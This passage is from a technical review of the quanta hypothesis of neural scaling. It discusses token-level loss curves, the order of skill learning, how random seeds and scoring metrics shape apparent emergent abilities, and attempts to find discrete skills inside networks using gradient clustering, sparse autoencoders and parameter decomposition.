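POLCA was tested on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer requires addition in that position, and some digits also require carrying a 1 from the position to the right. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position but not by whether they required a carry. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of digits required one. The highest share was 97% with POLCA and 79% with an earlier method that splits the loss by single parameters.

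That is strong evidence that a single token's loss can mix two skills that are separable inside the network. The comparison is somewhat biased toward POLCA, though, because each number is the best result among all the groups a method found. POLCA searches for groups along many directions, so it has more chances to find one made up almost entirely of carries.

The team then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Filtering left 26 directions, and 22 of them had at least one group of tokens that the team could describe with one or two parts of speech. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss moved one way for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and the opposite way for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. Some of the loss curves along these directions changed abruptly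 while the ordinary losses on the same tokens were smooth. Groups based on ordinary losses showed sudden changes only very early in training.

But a sudden drop in loss along one direction needn't change the model's predictions. If movement along one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.2 nats while movement along another raises it by 0.2, the prediction stays the same, even though both directions have steep curves. The result also depends on which directions are chosen, and Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice as an open question. In the Wikipedia experiment, they removed an average of 6,656 of the 12,600 tokens for each direction because the loss on those tokens rose along it. The groups' curves therefore fall partly because of this selection.

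Their definition of a breakthrough raises the same difficulty as the centre of a sigmoid, because a breakthrough starts where a curve bends most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. In the addition task, 36% of the POLCA groups had this point after step 1,000, by which time the mean loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary losses. This shows that some learning along single directions continues after the mean loss flattens, but not how sharp that learning is. The method also needs very frequent checkpoints, which is one reason the team has tried it only on small models.

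### The order in which skills appear

Researchers can also choose the skills in advance and test a model for each one during training. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying, capitalizing or translating a word, and 38 chained simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They proposed that models follow an "implicit curriculum", a stable order in which they learn simple skills before the combinations that need them.

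The team tested models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.93 and an average of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. Copying came first, then changes of case and word form, then translation and multi-step tasks. The team also compared composite tasks with their parts in 76 cases. In 54 of these, the model learned the composite no earlier than either part. In 19 it learned the composite before one part, and in three before both.

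The agreement depends on how learning is defined. The correlations dropped substantially when the threshold was relative to each model's own best score. Liu and colleagues' reasonable explanation is that a weak model can reach half of its own best score without being able to do the task. They think a fixed threshold better captures when the necessary computation starts to work. But a fixed threshold would give hard tasks a late learning time even if every task improved gradually, because they would take longer to reach 80%. The study also can't resolve how sudden the improvements were, because its checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, eight times the window in which induction heads formed.

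In *Coupled Scaling* (2026), Jie Wang, who was not involved in the work on token losses, reanalysed the published results for four of the models to test whether the order in which models learn tasks comes from composition, as hypothesised. If models can learn a composite task only after its parts, they should agree more often on the order of a composite and one of its parts than on the order of two unrelated tasks.

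When Wang ranked tasks by the area under their accuracy curves, pairs of models agreed on 91% of comparisons between a composite task and one of its parts, but on only 78% of comparisons between two unrelated simple tasks. However, composites are generally harder, so models agree more easily on their order relative to any simple task. Wang therefore held the composite fixed and compared its own parts with other simple tasks. Agreement was then only 3 percentage points higher for the composite's own parts, with a resampling range from −4 to +9. When he instead ranked tasks by the checkpoint with the steepest improvement, the measure closest to a learning time, agreement was 7 points lower for the composite's own parts. A second way of defining the parts gave differences of +8 points for the area measure and −10 for the checkpoint measure.

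Some of the composites were also poor tests. Six of the 20 in the main analysis contained a step that did nothing, such as reversing a single letter. Others had easier answer formats than their parts. At one checkpoint of an OLMo-2 model, accuracy was 81% for giving a word's first letter in capitals but 7% for giving the first letter. The three composites that appeared before both their parts in the original study all involved the first-letter task, so these reversals may reflect its format more than the order of learning.

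The reanalysis covers only four models and doesn't control for how hard or how common the simple tasks are. Wang treats it as a diagnosis of problems with the comparison. The models still shared an order, agreeing on 86% of comparisons even when the simple task was not part of the composite. How hard the tasks are in general, or how often they appear in the training text, could produce that agreement without any skill depending on another.

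## Token losses, random seeds and benchmark abilities across model size

The quanta hypothesis treats sudden learning during training and emergent abilities across model size as the same process, so it makes predictions about model size that can't be tested with training curves alone.

### From training time to model size

In the quanta hypothesis, a network's skills depend only on *n*, the number of quanta it has learned, because every network learns the quanta in the same order. Extra parameters and extra training steps both raise *n*. A large network partway through training should therefore have the same skills as a smaller network that has finished. If the large network learns a skill suddenly at some step, all networks below some size should lack that skill.

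The rules for capacity and learning time give the exchange rate. The *k*-th quantum fits only into networks with at least $N_k = Ck$ parameters, and a network with enough room learns it after $S_k = Tk^{\alpha+1}$ steps, so

$$S_k \propto N_k^{\,\alpha+1}$$

With α = 0.5, a skill that needs a network ten times as large also takes about 32 times as many steps to learn.

To infer from abrupt learning during training that skills also appear abruptly as model size increases, we need three assumptions besides a shared order of learning. First, small networks train for long enough that their capacity limits what they learn. Second, they can't learn a less accurate version of a skill that needs less capacity. If they could, the skill would improve gradually with size even if each network learned its own version suddenly. Third, larger networks keep the skills of smaller ones and add to them. Michaud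 and his co-authors accept that this third assumption may be false, and that scaling may completely change what a network learns.

The best support for a shared order is Xia and colleagues' finding that models with the same perplexity make similar predictions, whatever their size. This suggests plotting abilities against loss instead of size or time. Jason Wei and colleagues did this for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). For two families of models, the plots against training compute, parameters and perplexity looked alike, but perplexity and compute were so closely correlated in these families that their plots had to look alike. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues define an ability as emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it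 and models with a lower loss have it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that such abilities appear when the loss reaches "a certain tipping point". Loss is also the natural axis for the quanta hypothesis, since *n* determines both the loss and the list of skills.

A skill that is common but hard would break the link between how early in training a skill is learned and how large a model must be to learn it. Wei and colleagues point out that a task with many sequential reasoning steps may need a network with about as many layers. A shallow network can't learn such a skill, however often it is needed to predict the text, while a deep one might learn it early in training because it is so useful.

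Skills that need many parameters have a similar effect. Suppose one skill helps on one token in 1,000 but needs 10 million parameters. The same parameters could hold 1,000 rarer skills that need 10,000 parameters each and help on one token in 100,000 each. If every skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount, the rarer skills together reduce the mean loss ten times as much. A small network therefore gets a lower loss by learning the rarer skills instead of the common one, which a large network may learn early in training. A small trained model and a large half-trained model could then have the same mean loss but different skills.

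Factors other than model size also affect whether a model has an ability. Wei and his co-authors list 14 tasks on which LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored near chance, while Google's PaLM did better than chance with only 62 billion. PaLM had trained on 780 billion tokens and GPT-3 on 300 billion, so the amount of data could explain why PaLM did better than GPT-3, but it can hardly explain why PaLM did better than LaMDA, which had trained on 674 billion. Wei and his co-authors suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better data, with more code and more languages, and from a different way of encoding digits. In terms of quanta, changing the training text changes how often each skill is used, so a skill has no single threshold size.

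### Individual tokens in the Pythia models

Michaud and his co-authors looked for abrupt changes in loss as model size increases. They used the same Pythia measurements as for their scaling exponents, but compared the loss on each of the 10 million test tokens separately across all seven models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters.

On some tokens, the loss stayed high up to a certain model size and was much lower in every larger model. More often, it fell at several sizes. This doesn't match the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which each token depends on one quantum. In that version, with α = 0.083, a model with twice as many parameters should learn the missing quantum for about 6% of the tokens the smaller model can't yet predict. The loss on those tokens should fall to its final level, and the loss on all other tokens should stay the same.

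The distribution of token losses doesn't fit the simplest version either. If every token had loss *b* before the model learned its quantum and *a* afterwards, a histogram of the losses would have two peaks, and a larger model would have more tokens in the lower one. The parity task has such a distribution, with losses near either 0 or 1 bit. Pythia's losses have one peak, near zero, and a long spread of higher values. Larger models and later checkpoints of the same model have more tokens near zero, but these tokens contribute little to the mean loss. Most of the mean comes from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, which means the model gave the correct token a probability of between 3% and 0.1%.

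A histogram without two peaks is weaker evidence against discrete skills than it may seem. Some tokens are far less predictable than others even for a perfect model, so *a* and *b* must vary from token to token. This variation would blur the peaks even if every loss dropped sharply just once. Most individual losses improve at several model sizes, which is a more serious problem for the simple version because varying *a* and *b* can't produce that pattern.

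Michaud's team replies that most tokens are polygenic, so the loss on them falls in several stages as larger models learn more of the quanta involved.

Critics can argue that polygenic tokens, whose prediction depends on several skills, make the hypothesis unfalsifiable. The Pythia study measures each token's loss at seven model sizes, and six abrupt drops of the right heights can reproduce any decreasing curve through those points. A gradual decline therefore can't count against the hypothesis, even though a sharp drop counts in its favour.

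The charge is fair for this dataset, but the hypothesis does make a testable prediction about polygenic tokens. Because different tokens share quanta, the loss on every token that uses a given quantum should drop at the model size where that quantum appears. Seven models are too few to check this. Neighbouring models differ in size by an average factor of 2.6, and thousands of quanta might first appear within one such gap, so any group of tokens that improved between the same two models would seem to share a quantum. A series of 50 models over the same range would be a much better test. As the gaps between models shrink, the gradual curves should break up into separate steps if most tokens depend on only a few quanta, and stay smooth if learning is continuous. A token that depends on hundreds of quanta would look smooth in either case.

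The term "polygenic" comes from genetics, where researchers can identify a gene by reading DNA, without looking at the trait it influences. This makes the claim that many genes affect height testable. The quanta hypothesis needs a comparable way to identify a skill inside a network. Until there is one, calling a token polygenic only restates that its loss fell gradually.

Sharp drops in loss are also weaker evidence of abrupt learning when there are so many tokens to choose from, because some will occur by chance. Suppose each model's loss on a token were randomly high or low, with equal probability regardless of size. Across seven models, 6 of the 128 possible sequences, or 4.7%, would form a clean step, with every high loss in a smaller model than every low one. If 1% of the 10 million tokens behaved this way, about 4,700 would show a clean step with no learning behind it. The same problem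 affects the results of Wang and colleagues, who fitted steps to token losses over a twelvefold range of size.

### Do the jumps survive a change of seed?

In 2023, Michaud and his co-authors had only one run for each model size, and they noted that several runs with different seeds would show whether a jump was real or noise.

In January 2026, Michaud used models trained from other seeds to check tokens whose loss seemed to drop abruptly just above the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. On many of these tokens, the other models had already made partial progress. The original run had done badly on them, so the next improvement looked like a jump. Other tokens still showed a jump after this check.

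Many jumps should shrink in a test like this because researchers select them for being large. Suppose the loss on each token varies between 1 and 3 nats across seeds at the smaller size and is always 1 nat at the larger size. Someone searching for large drops will pick the tokens on which the smaller model happened to end up near 3 nats. A new run of the smaller model will average about 2 nats on those tokens, so the drop will shrink from about 2 nats to about 1.

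Surviving jumps are better evidence, but how much better depends on the number of seeds. If half of all runs at the smaller size make progress on a token, three extra runs will all fail one time in eight, while nine will all fail one time in 512. *PolyPythias* (2025) made the nine-run test possible by adding 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, which gives ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

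A larger test should look at each run's loss as well as the mean over seeds, the measure Michaud's team had proposed. If the mean declines smoothly with size, every run may be improving gradually, or each run may either have the skill or lack it, with the share that has it growing. Averaging over seeds can hide sudden changes just as averaging over tokens can. Michaud found that individual runs made partial progress on many tokens, which is evidence against an all-or-nothing skill on those tokens, although the runs might have learned only some of several quanta.

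Small models also differ more from one another than large ones do. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models' predictions converged early in training, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. This last phase was faster in larger models and never occurred in the smaller ones. Agreement was more reliable on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on rare tokens and content words.

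This makes single-run comparisons across model sizes least reliable on the rare tokens that small models are supposed to be unable to predict, which are the most important tokens for testing the quanta hypothesis. It doesn't conflict with the regular learning times that Wang and colleagues, among others, found across seeds. Those studies compared runs of one size, and a model may learn most tokens at a predictable time even if the skills it acquires near the limit of its capacity depend on chance.

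### Gradual change in the chance of success

Zhao and colleagues studied this role of chance with far more seeds. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one of runs that could handle the longer numbers and one of runs that couldn't. Depending on the seed, accuracy plotted against size could jump suddenly or rise steadily.

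Let π(*N*) be the share of successful runs at size *N*, *s*(*N*) their average score and *f*(*N*) the average score of the failures. The mean score is

$$\pi(N)\,s(N) + [1-\pi(N)]\,f(N)$$

As model size increased, π and *s* both rose mostly gradually, and so did the mean score. The most common score jumped once the successful runs became the larger cluster. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually get a score near the most common one, and so will usually see a jump.

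For example, suppose the chance of success at five successive model sizes is 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. Then 72% of series with one run per size would show a single clean jump from failure to success. The jump would come at different sizes in different series, even though nothing special happens at any of those sizes.

There was also a real threshold, but it was lower. One-layer networks added numbers of familiar length perfectly but could not add the longer ones, even when Zhao's team made the networks wider. Successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers in one series of networks and at two attention heads per layer in another, though most runs at those sizes still failed. A typical model can therefore first show an ability at a size well above the smallest at which a network can learn it.

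The two clusters remained when the team replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring method didn't cause them.

The experiments with language models gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, erased the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different restarts. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, almost all of the restarted models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. When it made up 10%, the models split into a cluster near 0% and a cluster at or above 25%, the score for guessing among four options. When it made up more than 20%, all 80 reached roughly the guessing level or better. Models with 1.5 billion parameters all reached that level with only 10% MMLU. The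 loss on MMLU answers also had more than one cluster across restarts, while the ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak.

In another task, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and one based on word order. Most six-layer networks ended up applying the grammatical rule to every new sentence, and some always applied the word-order rule. But most three-layer networks scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently.

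These results support the quanta hypothesis's assumption that a network either has a skill or lacks it, since this was often true of the trained networks. They count against its assumption that every network learns the first *n* quanta on a list, with *n* fixed by size, because networks of the same size learned different quanta. If the chance of learning quantum *k* depends only on the ratio *k*/*n*, the mean loss over many seeds still follows the power law $n^{-\alpha}$, for the same reason that the shape of each drop doesn't affect the exponent.

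It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary next-token prediction. Zhao's tasks mostly test whether a network generalises beyond its training examples, which is where results tend to vary between seeds. The MMLU clusters depended largely on whether a model had learned the answer format. The 80 restarts also began from the same pretrained lower layers, so they were not fully independent training runs.

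### How exact-match scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many emergent abilities come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a task requires an answer of *m* tokens and gives credit only if all of them are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its accuracy is $p^m$. A steady improvement in *p* can then look like a sudden jump in accuracy.

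To see how large the effect can be, suppose the loss per token is 1 nat for a model with 100 million parameters and falls with parameter count $N$ as $N^{-1/2}$. The probability of a correct token is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. The table applies this to ten-token answers.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
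| 100 million | 1.00 | 37% | 6.3 | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 2.7 | 4% |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100 billion | 0.03 | 97% | 0.3 | 73% |

The smallest model answers one problem in 22,000 correctly, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test with a few hundred problems. The 1-billion-parameter model will look barely better. The ability seems to appear between 1 and 10 billion parameters, although the number of wrong tokens fell most between the two smallest models.

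Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For long answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When the team instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. With more test problems, even the small models had an accuracy above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula $p^m$ predicts.

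"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. More than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. With about 40 measures and about ten model families, there are some 88,000 combinations in which a jump could appear by chance. The researchers could also create emergent abilities in image networks, whose scores normally improve steadily. For example, a network that compresses and reconstructs images improved smoothly with size in squared error, but it seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff.

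The geometric decline in accuracy with answer length also implies that four-digit addition was not a single quantum for the GPT-3 models. If a model could either do a whole addition problem or not do it at all, a 73% chance of getting a token right would mean that it solved 73% of the problems completely, whatever their length. The GPT-3 models' errors were much closer to independent across tokens. Four-digit addition could still consist of several quanta, since the small transformer that Nanda studied learned each digit of an addition suddenly and at a different time.

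But the quanta hypothesis also predicts a smooth average over tokens. The argument about metrics starts from a mean loss that falls smoothly with model size, and many small jumps could average out to such a curve. The argument refutes the claim that a jump in a benchmark score reveals a jump in the model, but it doesn't show that individual skills develop gradually. Schaeffer and his co-authors don't claim that it does. They write that language models may have truly emergent abilities, and call it an open question whether quanta are the origin of such abilities.

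*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the alternative measure, which counts wrong tokens. In its example, a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, when the correct answer is 9724. Changing one token would correct the answer, even though it is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to treat the count of wrong tokens as a measure of arithmetic ability. It is less of a problem for the argument about metrics, because a model that gets three digits right has still learned more about addition than one that gets none.

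Wei and colleagues had considered a year earlier whether scoring explained the jumps, and thought it at best an incomplete explanation. On three tasks in which models write out an answer, the jumps remained under measures that give partial credit. However, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show in simulations that two common measures of this kind, BLEU and ROUGE, can themselves change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly. Wei's team also found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models that scored near zero. That supports the argument about metrics, but the argument doesn't explain why the loss bent at the size where the scores began to rise.

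### Multiple-choice questions and the wrong answers

On multiple-choice tests, the model only has to rank a few options, so exact-match scoring of long answers can't explain the jumps there. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed them to the cutoff between right and wrong. The jumps disappeared when they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others).

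Wei and colleagues' earlier LaMDA results suggest a different reading. On three multiple-choice tasks, the models' loss on the right answer fell with size while their accuracy stayed at chance. But the average log-probability of the wrong answers rose along with that of the right answer. The two separated only at a certain model size, where accuracy also rose substantially.

Losses on right and wrong answers can fall together, even though the answers' probabilities must add up to 1, because small models were often confident for no good reason. Suppose that a model faces questions with two options and gives one of them 99%, chosen at random. Its average loss is 2.3 nats on the right answer and 2.3 on the wrong one. A larger model that gives both options 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats on each. The loss on the right answer has fallen by 70%, but the larger model is no better at identifying the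 right answer.

Du and colleagues also argue that the Brier score can improve when a model's ability does not. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75, which is better because lower scores are better, although both models ignore the question. They therefore argue that a measure for multiple-choice questions should reflect how well the model separates right options from wrong ones.

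This reply is strong because a smooth curve for the loss or the Brier score may mostly show models becoming less overconfident, while the ability the test is meant to measure may still begin at a particular size. But the reply doesn't establish that the ability begins suddenly. Wei's data cover three tasks, one of which has only 32 questions, with one model per size. The separation between right and wrong answers could have started at a smaller model size and been too small to see, and chance differences between runs could also have produced a clean-looking split.

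In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely different scores on individual questions tracked training compute, using 12 benchmarks and five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer's probability only with those of the other options, the share fell to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, but accuracy lowered the correlations further.

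Comparing the right answer with the wrong ones causes most of the loss of predictability. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% answers correctly if three wrong options get 20% each, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets all of the remaining 60%, although its loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. For any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. These variations don't average out over a benchmark, because the effect of a shift between two wrong options depends on how close the probability of each is to that of the right one. The team concluded that continuous measures such as the Brier score are not enough to make results predictable, so changing the metric solves less than the 2023 paper might suggest.

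The high correlations for log-probability show only that scores mostly move in one direction, which can happen without gradual learning. A score that was flat except for one jump halfway along the range of compute would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with compute, or about 0.75 if noise scrambled the order within each flat part. The scores on many of the questions could therefore have changed in a single step.

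### The weak quanta hypothesis and forecasting

Michaud has since proposed a "weak quanta hypothesis", which is more modest than the claim he and his co-authors made in 2023. Given the evidence on model size, such a hypothesis could still say that networks learn some skills as units, each of which a trained network may have or lack. It could not say that everything a network learns is discrete, since many apparent jumps turned into partial progress when the seed changed. It would also have to allow for chance in which skills a network of a given size learns. A claim this weak is likely to be true, because induction heads and the clusters in Zhao's experiments are examples of such skills. But it no longer explains the scaling laws, because gradual improvement could account for most of the fall in the mean loss.

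The strong version would be more useful for forecasting. Michaud's team suggested in 2023 that estimating how often a skill helps predict the training text could show when models will gain it. Suppose that a known skill helps on one token in 10,000 and first appears in models with 100 million parameters, and that another skill helps on one token in a million. The rarer skill should need 100 times as much data. The required model size grows as the frequency ratio to the power 1/(α+1), which gives about 2 billion parameters if α is 0.5 and 7 billion if α is 0.083. So even if the theory were exactly right, the forecasts from these two values of α would differ more than threefold.

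Estimating a skill's frequency would be harder still. It is easy to count how often a word appears, but not how often a skill such as tracking a character's beliefs would improve a prediction. A common but hard skill would also be learned much later than expected from its frequency.

The theory gives a rough idea of which benchmarks will improve suddenly. Michaud and his co-authors expect a sharp rise if a task depends on one quantum, or on several that are close together in the order of learning, and a gradual one if its quanta are spread out. The scoring rule also matters, because if a task needs five spread-out quanta and gives no credit for partial success, the score will stay low until the model learns the last one. Predicting how sharp the rise will be therefore requires knowing the parts of the task, which researchers often work out only after a model has succeeded.

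Extrapolating from a flat score can mislead. GPT-3 scored at chance on one test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. According to Wei and colleagues, PaLM later succeeded without a major change in architecture when Google scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters. Averages are easier to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite work by Gadre and others in which combining dozens of benchmarks gave clearer trends than any single one, just as averaging over millions of tokens gives a smooth loss curve.

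If chance decides which models near a threshold acquire an ability, a forecast should give the probability of success as well as the expected score, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. Their results also suggest an early warning, since a few models may succeed at sizes well below those where a typical one does. If 5% of runs at some size have an ability, training 59 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Training that many is practical for small transformers but not for large language models, so Zhao's team restarted from partly erased Qwen models instead of training each one from scratch.

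## Searches for discrete skills inside trained networks

The quanta hypothesis is about mechanisms inside a network, but loss curves show only their effects. A slow decline in one token's loss could come from either sudden or gradual learning, so researchers have also looked for skills in the network itself. If the hypothesis is right, a trained network should divide into separate parts, and each prediction should need only a few of them. Researchers could then list the parts, count how often the network uses each one, and check whether those frequencies follow a power law.

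### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and his co-authors made a first attempt to find such skills in 2023 by comparing gradients. For a single token, the gradient lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss on that token. If a network uses the same module to predict two tokens, that module's parameters should have similar gradients for both, whereas if it uses different modules, the two gradients should hardly overlap. The team therefore took similar gradients as a sign that the network was using the same skill.

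The calculation is expensive, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model:

1. They chose 10,000 tokens to which the model gave a probability above 90%, because a skill has to be present before anyone can find it. They also expected well-predicted tokens to be monogenic more often than others. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, which were very common and clustered poorly.
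2. They computed the gradient for each token, using only the parameters in the attention and feed-forward layers.
3. For each of the roughly 50 million pairs of tokens, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They converted this into a score between 0 and 1 based on the angle.
4. They gave the scores to spectral clustering, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups so that similarity is high within groups and low between them.

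With 400 clusters, many made sense. In one, the model continued number sequences, so the predicted tokens differed but followed the same rule. In another, it predicted line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the current line's length. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, though usually for a shared reason. In a model trained on children's stories, one cluster contained the comma after openings such as "One day", and another contained "time" after "Once upon a".

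The method puts each token in exactly one cluster, which assumes that every token is monogenic, meaning that predicting it depends on a single skill. Michaud's team called this assumption "likely unrealistic". If a token needs three skills, its gradient mixes the contributions of all three, and the method may group it with tokens that need any one of them.

If clusters correspond to quanta, their sizes should follow the same power law as the quanta's use frequencies. The parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that cluster size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes. Because the right number of clusters was unknown, Michaud and his co-authors repeated the clustering with many different numbers and measured the slope along the outer edge of the resulting curves. Between the 100th and the 1,000th largest cluster, the slope was −1.24, which means that cluster size fell 17-fold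 rather than the predicted 12-fold. They put the method's error at 0.2 or more and considered the two slopes compatible.

They also tried the method on the parity task, where they had set the frequencies themselves. The true slope was −1.4, but the clusters gave about −1.1. If the clustering flattened the slope for Pythia by the same amount, the true value would be about −1.5 and would no longer agree. This correction isn't safe to apply, though, because the bias depends on the gradients. In simulations with artificial gradients, the curves changed with the amount of noise, the number of dimensions and the number of clusters.

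The prediction of −1.08 is also uncertain, because it comes from an exponent that the team apparently fitted without a loss floor. The Chinchilla refit's exponent of 0.35 would imply a slope of −1.35, which is closer to the measured −1.24. The measurement is a weak test of the theory because it is compatible with both exponents. The measurement also relies on very small clusters, with 10,000 tokens split into 1,000 clusters, or ten each on average.

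### Features and how finely to divide them

Sparse autoencoders allow a token to depend on several things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It is trained to reproduce the activations accurately while using few directions. Each direction is a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a city or a programming error. The dictionary can have far more features than the layer has dimensions, which suits networks that store features in superposition.

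In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Larger autoencoders had features for rarer chemical elements. An element became likely to have its own feature once its frequency in the text was roughly one over the number of features in use. This resembles the quanta hypothesis, in which extra capacity makes room for rarer skills, but only the autoencoder's capacity varied here. The result therefore shows how autoencoders gain features, and language models may not gain skills in the same way. For instance, Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder.

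Larger dictionaries also split existing features, replacing a broad one with several narrower ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured this with transcoders, a related tool that reproduces a layer's output from a few features. In one comparison, 57% of the features in a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one close match in a dictionary of about 32,000. The number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every example in the training text.

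Feature splitting makes skills hard to count. Suppose a feature for punctuation in computer code is active on 1% of tokens, and a larger dictionary replaces it with ten features, each active on 0.1%. The list of features gets longer and the slope of its use frequencies changes, although the language model hasn't changed. Unless one dictionary size is the right one, these frequencies can't confirm or refute a predicted exponent. Calling the narrow features separate quanta wouldn't help much, because a network that refines a concept in ever smaller stages is hard to tell from one that improves gradually.

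Some features don't divide naturally because they vary continuously or take up several dimensions. In 2024, Joshua Engels, Michaud and others found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied the skill behind one of the 2023 clusters, predicting line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve that winds through several dimensions of its activations. Attention heads twist this curve in a way that reveals how much room is left on the line, which the model can then compare with the length of the next word.

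Sparse autoencoders cover the curve with overlapping features, each active for a certain range of counts. The number of features depends on how finely the dictionary divides the curve, so one could describe the same mechanism with one feature, ten or a hundred. Line-breaking could still be a single quantum, with the curve as one of its parts.

But if character counting is a quantum, it would be one that a model can have to varying degrees. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared one model's character-count activations with a helix. The helix fitted well for counts from 20 to 150, with an R² of 0.69, but R² fell to 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. Further training on placing line breaks reduced the average error to 4.6 characters, while training the activations to follow an idealised helix reduced it to 7.3. Without either kind of training, the model more often broke lines 40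 to 100 characters too early. The improvement from the helix training was also spread across many dimensions, since copying the 1,024 most important directions of the change into the original model recovered only about 68% of it.

A model can therefore have this skill and still have a lot of room to improve. That fits the manifold account, in which learning refines an approximation, better than the idea that a skill is a unit a network has either learned or not. The curve could still first form abruptly during training.

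### Taking the parameters apart

Features describe what a network represents, whereas a quantum is a module that computes something, so a quantum should correspond to part of the network's parameters. In early 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a way to find such parts. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), their method writes a trained network as a sum of components, chosen so that only a few are active on each input. Several can be active at once, so the method doesn't assume that tokens are monogenic. A related method looks for directions in parameter space that can be used to reconstruct the gradients of individual examples. It resembles the 2023 clustering, except that one gradient can combine several directions.

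The first version was very expensive to run and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper one that was also better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a further version to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each of 24 weight matrices *W* as a sum of simple pieces:

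$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Piece *c* responds to one pattern of activations, $v_c$, and adds another pattern, $u_c$, to the output. A separate network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the prediction. To enforce this, training removes pieces at random and searches for the removals that change the prediction most.

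Allowing any combination matters because the method could otherwise create a separate piece for every example and switch all the others off. If the others may be switched back on, these spurious pieces add up and spoil the prediction.

The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, and on average 205 mattered for any one token. Some have recognisable roles. One responds to forms of the verb "to be", and another is specific to emoticons. When Bushnaq's team edited the emoticon piece by hand, the model began to complete emoticons with an "o", although they acknowledge that they picked an easy case.

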